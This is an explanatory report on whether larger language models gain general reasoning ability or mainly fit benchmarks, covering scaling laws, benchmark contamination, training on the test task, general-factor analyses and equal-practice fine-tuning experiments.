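# Whether larger language models reason better on new problems or only fit benchmarks

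## What a model family, a benchmark and a new problem are

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually release these models in several sizes, and the larger ones usually score higher on tests of mathematics, coding or logic. Researchers disagree about whether the larger models reason better, in a way that carries over to new problems, or only fit the tests more closely.

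### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. During training the model predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm then nudges the parameters so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. "Size" in this field means the parameter count, N: a 7B model has seven billion. The number of tokens that the model processes in training is D. Training compute, C, is the total arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and a rule of thumb links the three:

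C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, got the 6 by counting operations. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4N. The count leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers and a usually small term that depends on the length of the passage. Training a 7B model on two trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

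Many recent models have two possible values of N because they use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of the network into blocks and runs only a few of them on any one token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The formula should use the active count, which gives about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations; the total count would overstate the compute tenfold. The next smaller model, described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), has 12 billion active parameters but was trained on 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA had shortened Ultra's run after training became unstable. Ultra therefore has 4.6 times Super's active parameters but only about 3.7 times its compute. Size and compute usually rise together, but not always in proportion, so a chart against size will look slightly different from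 a chart against compute.

The formula covers only pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Developers then fine-tune the model on worked answers and use reinforcement learning to reward good ones. The model can also use more or fewer tokens to reason before giving its final answer. Both the later training and the amount of reasoning can change a score without changing N.

### Families, benchmarks and the S-shaped curve

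*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) defines a model family as a set of models trained in the same way that differ only in scale. Few real families meet that standard. Of the five studied in the paper, only Delphi, a series of research models from 447 million to 25 billion parameters, explicitly follows one data recipe. According to NVIDIA (2025), the two larger Nemotron 3 models also differ from the smallest in the design of their expert blocks and in the number format used for training. This report uses "family" more loosely to mean models of several sizes that one developer made by a similar recipe, so some of the difference between models in a family may come from the recipe.

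A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, a way of grading the answers, and a protocol that sets the prompt's wording and how the model's answers are sampled. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school word problems, while AIME, an American mathematics competition, supplies 30 harder problems a year. A score measures performance only on those problems under that protocol, but people want to draw broader conclusions from it. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) suggest stating a capability as a claim about a domain, for example, that a model can do addition over the integers. In these terms, the dispute about larger models is over how far the domain extends beyond the benchmark. They also warn that a low score is ambiguous, since a model can fail because it misunderstood the question.

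A family's growth curve plots its score on one benchmark against size or compute, usually on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. The curve often has the shape of an S. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, building on earlier work, give a simple account of why. Suppose an answer takes T tokens and each comes out right with probability p, independently of the rest. The whole answer is then right with probability p^T. With T = 100, a p of 97% gives a score of about 5%, a p of 99% gives 37%, and a p of 99.9% gives 90%. Prediction error on single tokens falls smoothly as a power of compute, and putting that into the formula yields

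accuracy ≈ exp(−A·T / C^α)

where A and α are constants fitted to data. Against log C this is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Near the top progress is expensive: with commonly used exponents, halving the remaining errors takes about 90 times the compute. Real tokens are not independent, so the account is an idealization, but *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits the same form to measured scores. Multiple-choice tests start from chance, 25% with four options, and need rescaling first.

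The flat start of the curve can be long. Every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5 and 2% on GSM8K, while the one trained with 10²³ reached 25.9%. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of models and found that the best scores attainable after post-training follow an S-curve in log compute, but among models fresh from pretraining, one with more compute often scored below one with less. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that scores on some tasks level off early or even fall with scale. Because the S-curve flattens at both ends, equal gaps in percentage points need not mean equal improvements.

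### Three ways in which training can fit a benchmark

The crudest is contamination, where the training data contain the test questions or answers, or close copies of them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3. In one dataset they found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word. (The Olmo team has since fixed the error.) They also looked for items that pose the same task as a benchmark problem in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found such items for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces problems, which come from programming contests. The MBPP figure is not very surprising, since the exercises include tasks such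 as flattening a nested list, which any large body of code will contain many times. But developers' usual filters look for matching text, and no single filter the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the reworded copies.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training without using the test questions themselves. The developers of StableLM 2, for instance, rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra contains a clear case. The company generated many new questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks, without using the test portions, and tested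 the data on an existing Nemotron model. The model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. Its mathematics average rose only from 87.6 to 87.9, though it had less room to improve. NVIDIA intended the data to help across tasks. The GPQA gain is compatible with that, but equally with the model having learned what GPQA questions look like.

Contamination is hard to separate from training on the test task in practice. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in MuSR, which tests reasoning over short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model had not seen. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 was near chance on those puzzles before the fine-tuning. The gain on the unseen half is more troubling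 for anyone who holds back part of a benchmark as a safeguard, because scores on unseen questions from the same source can rise without the model improving on problems from elsewhere.

Developers can also fit a benchmark by selection, choosing data or checkpoints (saved versions of a model) according to test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures through extensive trials scored on benchmarks. They count this as training on the test task, but it should be treated separately because it can work even when the data contains no test-like questions. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA chose the final pretraining checkpoint from a large set of candidates for its balance of knowledge, mathematics and code. High scores found by selection reflect both real quality and luck. Suppose twenty checkpoints would each solve 60% of all problems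 of a certain kind, and a developer tests each on 100 such problems. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about five points, and the best of the twenty will typically score about 69%. The real inflation is smaller because checkpoints from one run tend to miss the same questions.

Models in the same family usually share much of their training data, so these practices tend to affect every size. An equal boost at every size would raise all the scores without changing the gap between them, so fitting to the benchmark can explain why a larger model scores higher only if the fit increases with size.

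### Four grades of "new"

Testing whether a model only fits a benchmark requires problems it has not seen, and "new" can mean several things. In the mildest sense, a new problem is an old one with different numbers, such as finding the greatest common factor of some pair other than 3450 and 24380. Changing the numbers often leaves the solution method the same, as *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes of benchmarks built this way, so a model that has memorized the method will still solve the problem.

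A newly written problem of the same type requires more of a model. Next year's AIME is the standard example. Its 30 questions are unpublished, but they will cover the usual topics at roughly the usual difficulty, so a model that knows many methods mainly needs to recognize which one applies.

Some new problems combine known steps into longer solutions. Sun and colleagues trained models to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then tested them on a twelve-sided figure. They also trained models on common factors of whole numbers and, separately, on the roots of polynomials, then tested them on a problem that needs both skills, finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. (Both factor, and the shared factor is x² + 1.) Failure on such problems is hard to interpret, because a model that knows exactly what to do and gets each step right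 99% of the time will still finish a ten-step problem correctly only 90% of the time, and a fifty-step problem 61% of the time.

The last grade is a problem of an unfamiliar type, where the practised method does not lead to the answer. One of Sun and colleagues' training problems asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a solver can answer by splitting the cases by the number of c's. The matching test problem asks for the number of words of length n from three letters with n − 1 copies of each. Listing cases is impractical for general n, but a solver can count all 3^n strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter.

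Success at one grade does not establish success at the next. Sun and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they fine-tuned Qwen models on the training half of each pairing. Scores improved notably on more complex instances of a practised problem, only a little on combinations of skills, and hardly at all where the strategy had to change. The experiment measured how far narrow practice spreads in models from early 2025, so it does not show the limits of current systems.

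Whether a type of problem is unfamiliar depends on the model's training data as well as on the problem. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models, so assigning this grade is partly a matter of judgement.

### What paired growth curves should show

The most direct check is to give every model in a family both the public benchmark and a fresh test of matched difficulty, whose problems were either written after the training data were fixed or kept private. Each family then has two growth curves, one for each test. The public-fresh gap is the distance between them at a given model size.

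If larger models reason better in general, scores on the public benchmark and on fresh problems rise together as size increases. If the gain is specific to the benchmark, the public score rises and the fresh score stays flat. If size brings both kinds of gain, both scores rise but a gap remains, and it may widen. If size helps with only some kinds of reasoning, the result will depend on which pair of tests is compared. A small gap that stays constant across sizes is weak evidence of anything, since the fresh problems may be a little harder.

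Here is an invented example with two families, each of which has a 7B and a 70B model.

| Family and size | Public test | Fresh test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 7B | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| A, 70B | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| B, 7B | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| B, 70B | 85% | 62% | 23 points |

B's larger model beats A's on a public leaderboard, 85% to 80%, but trails it by 16 points on fresh problems. B's lead among the smaller models also shrinks, from 15 points on the leaderboard to 2 on the fresh problems.

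B's larger model still reasons better than its smaller one on problems this new. Its fresh score is 62%, up from 40%, and fitting the public benchmark can't explain that rise. The improvement is smaller than the public score suggests, and smaller than A's. The table doesn't show whether the gap between B's public and fresh scores came from leaked questions, practice on the task or selection by score. It also doesn't separate the effect of more parameters from that of more compute, because if both sizes of a family trained on the same number of tokens, the larger one also had ten times the compute.

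## The view that larger models gain a general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, including benchmarks that seem to have little in common. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how the same models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

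A single broad ability would explain this pattern more simply than developers fitting their models to each benchmark separately. On this view, models differ mainly in that ability, and a larger model has more of it than a smaller one from the same family. Separate fitting should produce uneven scores, with each model strong on the benchmarks its developer worked on, because leaked answers to a law exam don't improve a model's programming, and different developers would have leaks and practice material for different tests. If larger models do have more of a broad ability, it should also help them on problems that no developer prepared for.

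### Eight benchmarks, three components

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) turned this idea into a quantitative theory. It gathered the scores of 77 base models (models that have only been pretrained) on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families and had between 70 million and 180 billion parameters. The benchmarks included GSM8K; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects; HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks; and HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

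That makes a table of 77 rows and eight columns. Principal component analysis is a standard way to find out how many numbers per model are needed to reproduce it. The method first finds the weighted sum of the eight scores on which the models differ most, and each model's value on that sum is its first component. It then finds the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the eight benchmarks were unrelated and had equal spreads, each component would account for about an eighth of the variation. In this table, the first component accounted for nearly 80%, and the first three together for about 97%.

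The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, and Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

The 80% figure needs careful interpretation because the models' training compute varied nearly 50,000-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Over such a range, the strongest models will beat the weakest at almost any task. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about comparing models released years apart. Also, only two of the eight benchmarks, GSM8K and HumanEval, test mathematics or programming, so the average of all eight does not mainly measure reasoning.

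Not every score rose with size, either. In Meta's OPT family, the HellaSwag score rose from 31% to 76% between the 125-million and the 66-billion-parameter model. The MMLU score stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, as it would at the flat start of an S-curve. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 43% to 35%.

### What compute buys in different families

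Ruan and colleagues then related the components to training. For a model in family f they proposed

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

where S is the model's list of components, C is its training compute (estimated as 6ND), and θ_f and ν_f are constants for the family. θ_f sets how much each component changes when compute grows by a fixed factor, such as ten. ν_f is the family's starting point. For the first component, this straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family that had a consistent recipe (an R² above 0.9). That is less impressive than it sounds, since many families have only three to five sizes, and almost any steady rise through so few points gives a high R². It is more telling that the same pattern turned up in family after family.

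Families can differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, because θ_f and ν_f vary. Falcon-180B used about eleven times the training compute of Qwen1.5-14B, yet both scored close to 70% on MMLU. A larger model from one family may not beat a smaller one from another, so the claim that size brings ability applies within families. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, so that family's slope θ_f describes what a larger model gains when the amount of text stays the same.

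Model families also differ in the kind of ability they gain from compute. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training Llama-2-7B further, mostly on code. This raised the HumanEval score from 13% to 34% and lowered the MMLU score from 44% to 31%, without changing the parameter count. Microsoft's Phi-2 reached 49% on HumanEval with about a quarter of Llama-2-7B's compute. But on XWinograd, a set of two-option pronoun puzzles in several languages, it scored 53%, barely above chance, against 75% for Llama-2-7B. Ruan and colleagues also found Phi to be an outlier in efficiency, and they suspect this is because C leaves out the compute used to generate Phi's synthetic training text. A single general ability does not describe such differences well, so the theory needs more than one component.

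### Predicting strong models from weak ones

A few components might summarize existing scores and still be useless for anything new. To test this, Ruan and colleagues took tasks outside the set of benchmarks and modelled the accuracy on each as

accuracy ≈ σ(β·S + a)

where β·S is a weighted sum of the components, a is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) bends a straight line into an S-curve. Put another way, the log-odds of success, log(p/(1−p)), rise in a straight line with the weighted sum. They fitted the weights on the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, then predicted the other 30.

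Earlier researchers had called four of the tasks "emergent", because small models score near chance and larger ones seem to succeed suddenly. The four tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by fitting only on models up to a quarter of the usual compute limit and by dropping GSM8K from the inputs. The components predicted the stronger models' scores far more accurately than training compute or parameter count did. On a further task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the method predicted that scores would rise, but not their exact course. In a test on agents, which are models that act over many steps, the method predicted GPT-4's scores from those of much weaker models.

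The method predicts GPT-4's score as an agent from its scores on MMLU, HumanEval and other benchmarks, not from its size. In the test, a relation between simple benchmarks and harder tasks, learned from weak models, still held for strong ones. This is evidence against the view that models are fitted to each benchmark separately. If a developer had inflated a model's MMLU score and improved nothing else, the model should fall short of its predicted score on the harder task. But preparation that raised both scores would leave the prediction accurate, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for contamination.

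This evidence is all from 2024 and covers models that are now old, but there have been later tests. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate. Those for GSM8K were reasonably accurate, though slightly off when the models answered without working through the steps.

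In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested whether a few factors could account for scores across a much broader table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with only 23% of the scores known. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and most were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Using two factors, they predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. When they predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release and five of its own scores, the median error was 4.83 points. All 133 benchmarks had weights of the same sign on the first factor, which supports the idea of a shared factor, though the study did not test its link to compute. An error of nearly five points is also large compared with some of the effects in dispute, so a model could gain four points on one benchmark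 from leaked questions without standing out.

Some evidence suggests that the common factor matters less among recent models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same kind of analysis to four benchmarks, period by period. The first component's share of the variance peaked at 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, then fell to 64% for those from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. The last group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a share of 90% among 42 models with complete scores on four benchmarks, but their models range from very small to the best available, which raises the share. The two results could both be right, since a common factor can explain most of the variation across a wide range of models but much less of the variation among the best ones.

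### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and few models take all the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, not its compute. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

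Ho and colleagues estimated all these values jointly from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible pairs. Models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The fit used no information about size, compute or release date. To fix the units, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to zero and its slope to one. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. Epoch AI maintains a version of the scale, now with 41 benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

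Several results from this work are evidence for a general ability. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute in three generations of Llama models, and each tenfold increase in compute added 0.3 to 0.5 units. For comparison, the best available models gained about 0.55 units a year from added compute and better methods together. A model's single capability score also predicts its individual benchmark scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that have more than 40 scores.

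C also predicts a model's time horizon, which was not among its inputs. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from C to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when they used single benchmarks instead. We would expect this if each benchmark measures a general ability plus some quirks of its own, because the quirks partly cancel in the combined score. The time-horizon tasks all involve software, so they show less about how broad the ability is than a more varied set would.

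### What the single scale can miss

The residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, show where one number does not fully account for a model's results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above its prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored below prediction and Gemini models above. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the leftover pattern "Claudiness", which Ho and colleagues describe as strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A high residual on one coding benchmark could mean that Claude is unusually good at software or only at that benchmark. Scores on other coding tests would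 help distinguish these explanations.

Some kinds of fitting to benchmarks would leave little or no residual in the statistical fit. If leaked questions raise every model's log-odds on a benchmark by the same amount, the benchmark gets a lower difficulty, D. If one developer prepares a model equally well for every benchmark, the model gets a higher C. And if stronger models gain more than weaker ones from leaks on a particular benchmark, a steeper α can absorb much of the difference. The residuals mainly reflect boosts to particular models on particular benchmarks, so benchmark fitting that increases with model size could easily be mistaken for capability on this scale.

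Ho and colleagues also looked for benchmark gaming directly. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight AI developers had publicly reported a score on it. They compared nine optimized-for benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later to keep the difficulty similar. They estimated each model's capability once from each group, putting one benchmark in both groups to give the estimates common units, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks. Estimates from the optimized-for group averaged 0.12 units higher, which is between two and three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large (p-values from 0.1 to 0.37), so the result is not statistically significant.

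This counts against the more extreme versions of the rival view. If scores on the benchmarks that developers advertise came mostly from preparation, models should do much worse on the benchmarks that developers ignore. But the test could not reliably detect a modest effect. An average p-value of 0.22 suggests that chance alone typically produces differences of 0.1 to 0.15 units, so a true difference would probably have to reach 0.2 or 0.3 units, equivalent to four to seven months of progress, to stand out.

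The definition of "optimized-for" is also loose. A developer may report a score on a test it never trained for, and practice on coding problems may help with coding benchmarks that no developer reports. Either would shrink the measured difference. The comparison used only recent benchmarks, which excluded GSM8K and MMLU, whose questions have had years to spread online. When Ho and colleagues collected their data, they also tried to avoid models heavily optimized for one benchmark, which is sensible for building a general scale but makes gaming harder to find. Since 0.12 is an average over models, it does not show whether the difference grows with model size.

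### What the common factor could be

Psychologists have argued about a similar inference for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and proposed a single general intelligence as the cause. Krakauer distinguishes this well-established correlation from the claim that one underlying capacity produces it.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation between language models, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples. They suspect that their benchmarks were too alike, which would inflate the figure, and they declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence.

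The factor may be largely knowledge. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac think "achievement" describes it better than intelligence, because it resembles the accumulated knowledge and practised skill that psychologists call crystallized intelligence. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. A larger model that stores more facts and methods would do better on nearly every benchmark, and on next year's AIME as well, but its advantage might shrink when a problem needs a method it has not stored. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that parameter count explained only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor, and gets better predictions for unseen benchmarks from a factor model that includes parameter count.

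Shared preparation for similar tests could also produce a common factor. But unequal preparation seems to obscure the common ranking more than it creates it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before testing it, and the rankings on different benchmarks agreed more closely (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*). Models therefore still differ in some common way after equal practice, though this could still be a difference in knowledge.

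There may also be no single ability behind the factor. Godfrey Thomson raised this objection to Spearman in 1916, and a version of it applies to language models. Suppose there are 1,000 small skills, and a model that has one is no more or less likely to have another. Each benchmark draws on a random 700 of them. Any two benchmarks will then share about 490 skills, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.7, close to the median that Epoch AI found. If larger models also pick up more of the skills, the correlations will be higher.

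In that case, a larger model would do better on every existing benchmark and on new problems that draw on the same 1,000 skills, but it would have no particular advantage on problems that require other skills. Correlations among existing benchmarks cannot distinguish this from a general ability, so testing for one requires problems unlike the benchmarks.

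## The view that scores reflect training for the test

Two equally able models can get different scores if one was trained on more text that resembles the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to select such text for pretraining. A program places benchmark examples and a sample of pretraining documents in a common space where similar texts lie close together. It scores each sampled document by its distance from the benchmark examples, and a classifier trained on those scores ranks the entire pool of documents. The benchmark examples are used only to rank the documents, but the model still trains on more text that resembles the test.

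If training for the test explains why some models score higher than others, the differences should disappear once every model has had the same training for it. In their study of training on the test task, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning all their models on the same material before comparing them.

### Fifty-six models before and after equal practice

They took 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because around then developers began to describe pretraining methods that could amount to practice for the test. The teams behind Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo, for instance, mixed instruction data (requests paired with suitable responses) into the pretraining text. The researchers then fitted

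A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score that guessing would give. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The formula assumes that the older models guess until log C reaches a threshold c, after which accuracy rises in a straight line with slope α. The number of interest is θ, the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It came to 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

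Next they fine-tuned every model, making three passes through the data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with answers. Even the mathematics set came to only 600 million tokens over the three passes, or 0.03% of Llama 2's pretraining data.

The newer models' lead disappeared. The remaining difference of about half a point on each benchmark was not statistically significant, and on MMLU it favoured the older models. Many older models had risen from chance to well above it, while the newer models gained little, as one would expect if the newer models had already been trained for the test.

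The result held under several changes to the set-up. Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference. When the researchers gave the newer models the best of several learning rates and kept the original settings for the older ones, the MMLU difference reversed but was still only half a point. They also divided the models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and that lead disappeared in the same way.

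The study rules out a real advantage more firmly on MMLU than on GSM8K. In a separate causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the part of the newer models' lead that practice does not explain. It was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and zero on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). A true advantage of up to about six points on GSM8K, about a third of the original lead, would therefore fit the data.

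### Recreating the lead

If practice produced the newer models' lead, training older models on the practice material should produce a similar one. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on this material, using only models that had at least as much compute as the smallest newer one. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead over the older ones. Fine-tuning both the older and newer models reduced the difference between the two groups to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

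Training the older models for the test also made them harder to distinguish from newer ones. A classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K score could tell older models from newer ones 74% of the time. After the older models were trained for the test, its success rate fell to 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a classifier can't learn much from 56 models, so the similar size of the two leads is better evidence.

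Two further checks used the format of the questions. In the format normally used for MMLU, the prompt lists four options and the model answers with a letter. The alternative, a cloze test, requires the same knowledge, but the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

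Evaluators normally score HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, in the cloze format, without listed options. The newer models had no significant lead on these tests in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both tests with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions reduced the difference to about one point. When the researchers scored MMLU without listed options, the newer models' lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8.

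Most of the newer models' advantage on MMLU therefore came from skill at answering lettered questions, not from noticeably greater knowledge. The format checks are also evidence against leaked test questions being the main cause, since a model that had memorized the answers should do better in either format. This argument applies only to multiple-choice tests. GSM8K has no options to list or remove, so the newer models' much larger lead there could come more from leaks, or from having learned some mathematics.

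### Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5

The same adjustment changes comparisons between families. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose three that had probably been trained on very different amounts of test-like material. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia on a curated collection of datasets that probably contains little of it. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web text, which may contain more. Alibaba explicitly included instruction data in the pretraining data for Qwen 1.5. The compute figures below use the 6ND rule.

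| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 2.2 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 | 7B to 70B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² to 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.5B to 14B | 2.4 to 4 trillion | 7.2 × 10²¹ to 3.4 × 10²³ |

As released, Qwen 1.5 looked like the best family on both benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 at similar compute. No Pythia model did better than chance, so making Pythia larger might have seemed pointless. After equal training for the tests, all three families followed much the same upward trend, and none was clearly better than the others.

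The table shows that the families overlap only partly in compute. The largest Pythia model used about a quarter of the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, so "the same trend" for those two families means that one curve roughly continues the other. Qwen 1.5 overlaps with both, which allows a more direct comparison. Its 1.8B model used 2.6 × 10²² FLOPs, close to Pythia-12B's 2.2 × 10²², and practice removed most of the apparent difference between the families at that level of compute.

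The larger Pythia models had an advantage over the smaller ones, but it showed in their scores only after the models were trained for the test.

That pair of models also shows that the shared trend follows compute more closely than parameter count, since the Pythia model has over six times as many parameters as the other. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report a similar case at larger scale, in which Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B. The larger model has almost nine times the parameters, but the two used similar training compute because the smaller one was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

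*LLMs on the Line* (2025) independently supports the idea that data explains much of the difference between families. When each model's prediction error, or loss, on one dataset is plotted against its loss on another, models trained on the same data tend to fall along one curve. Changing the pretraining data shifts the curve, but model size has little or no effect on it, so a larger model mostly sits further along the same curve.

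Equal practice also shrinks the apparent progress over time. Including newer models raised the best scores at each level of compute above those from before November 2023, but after the adjustment this improvement was about a sixth as large on MMLU and a fifth as large on GSM8K. Models also moved by 4.8 places on average in the MMLU ranking, and one moved by 16.

### Sudden gains at smaller scales

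Performance on MMLU and GSM8K was a standard example of "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined whether training for the test would change this threshold. They fine-tuned the older models, tested them at intervals, and estimated the threshold each time.

Before models trained on any practice questions, their accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly the compute of Pythia-6.9B. This threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²¹ after 6,400 practice questions, 1.1 × 10²¹ after 16,000, and about 6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000, a more than twentyfold drop that brought it near the compute of Pythia-410M. On GSM8K the threshold fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹, but this took 320,000 practice problems.

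The curves also became straighter. A straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after 64,000 practice questions. For GSM8K, the figure rose from 52% to 86%.

A well-known alternative explanation is that accuracy gives no credit for a near miss, so steady improvement can look sudden. One remedy is the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the options are from the correct answer. On MMLU, the sharp rise remained with the Brier score but disappeared with the cloze format, so the lettered options seem to matter more here than the all-or-nothing scoring. A small model may be able to answer a fair number of the questions but fail to match its answers to the letters.

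The results on GSM8K are harder to interpret. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also found that fine-tuning moves the threshold for emergence to smaller scales. It used this shift in models trained with up to four times less compute to predict when the ability to do a task would emerge. But the paper leaves open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of a new one.

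### Why the larger model still scores higher

Equal practice removed the differences between older and newer models, but scores still rose with compute. After the adjustment, the formula accounted for 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%, and 96% of the variation in GSM8K scores, up from 90%. Because θ was close to zero, almost all of that came from compute. Preparation therefore explains the gaps between model families much better than it explains the rise in scores within each family.

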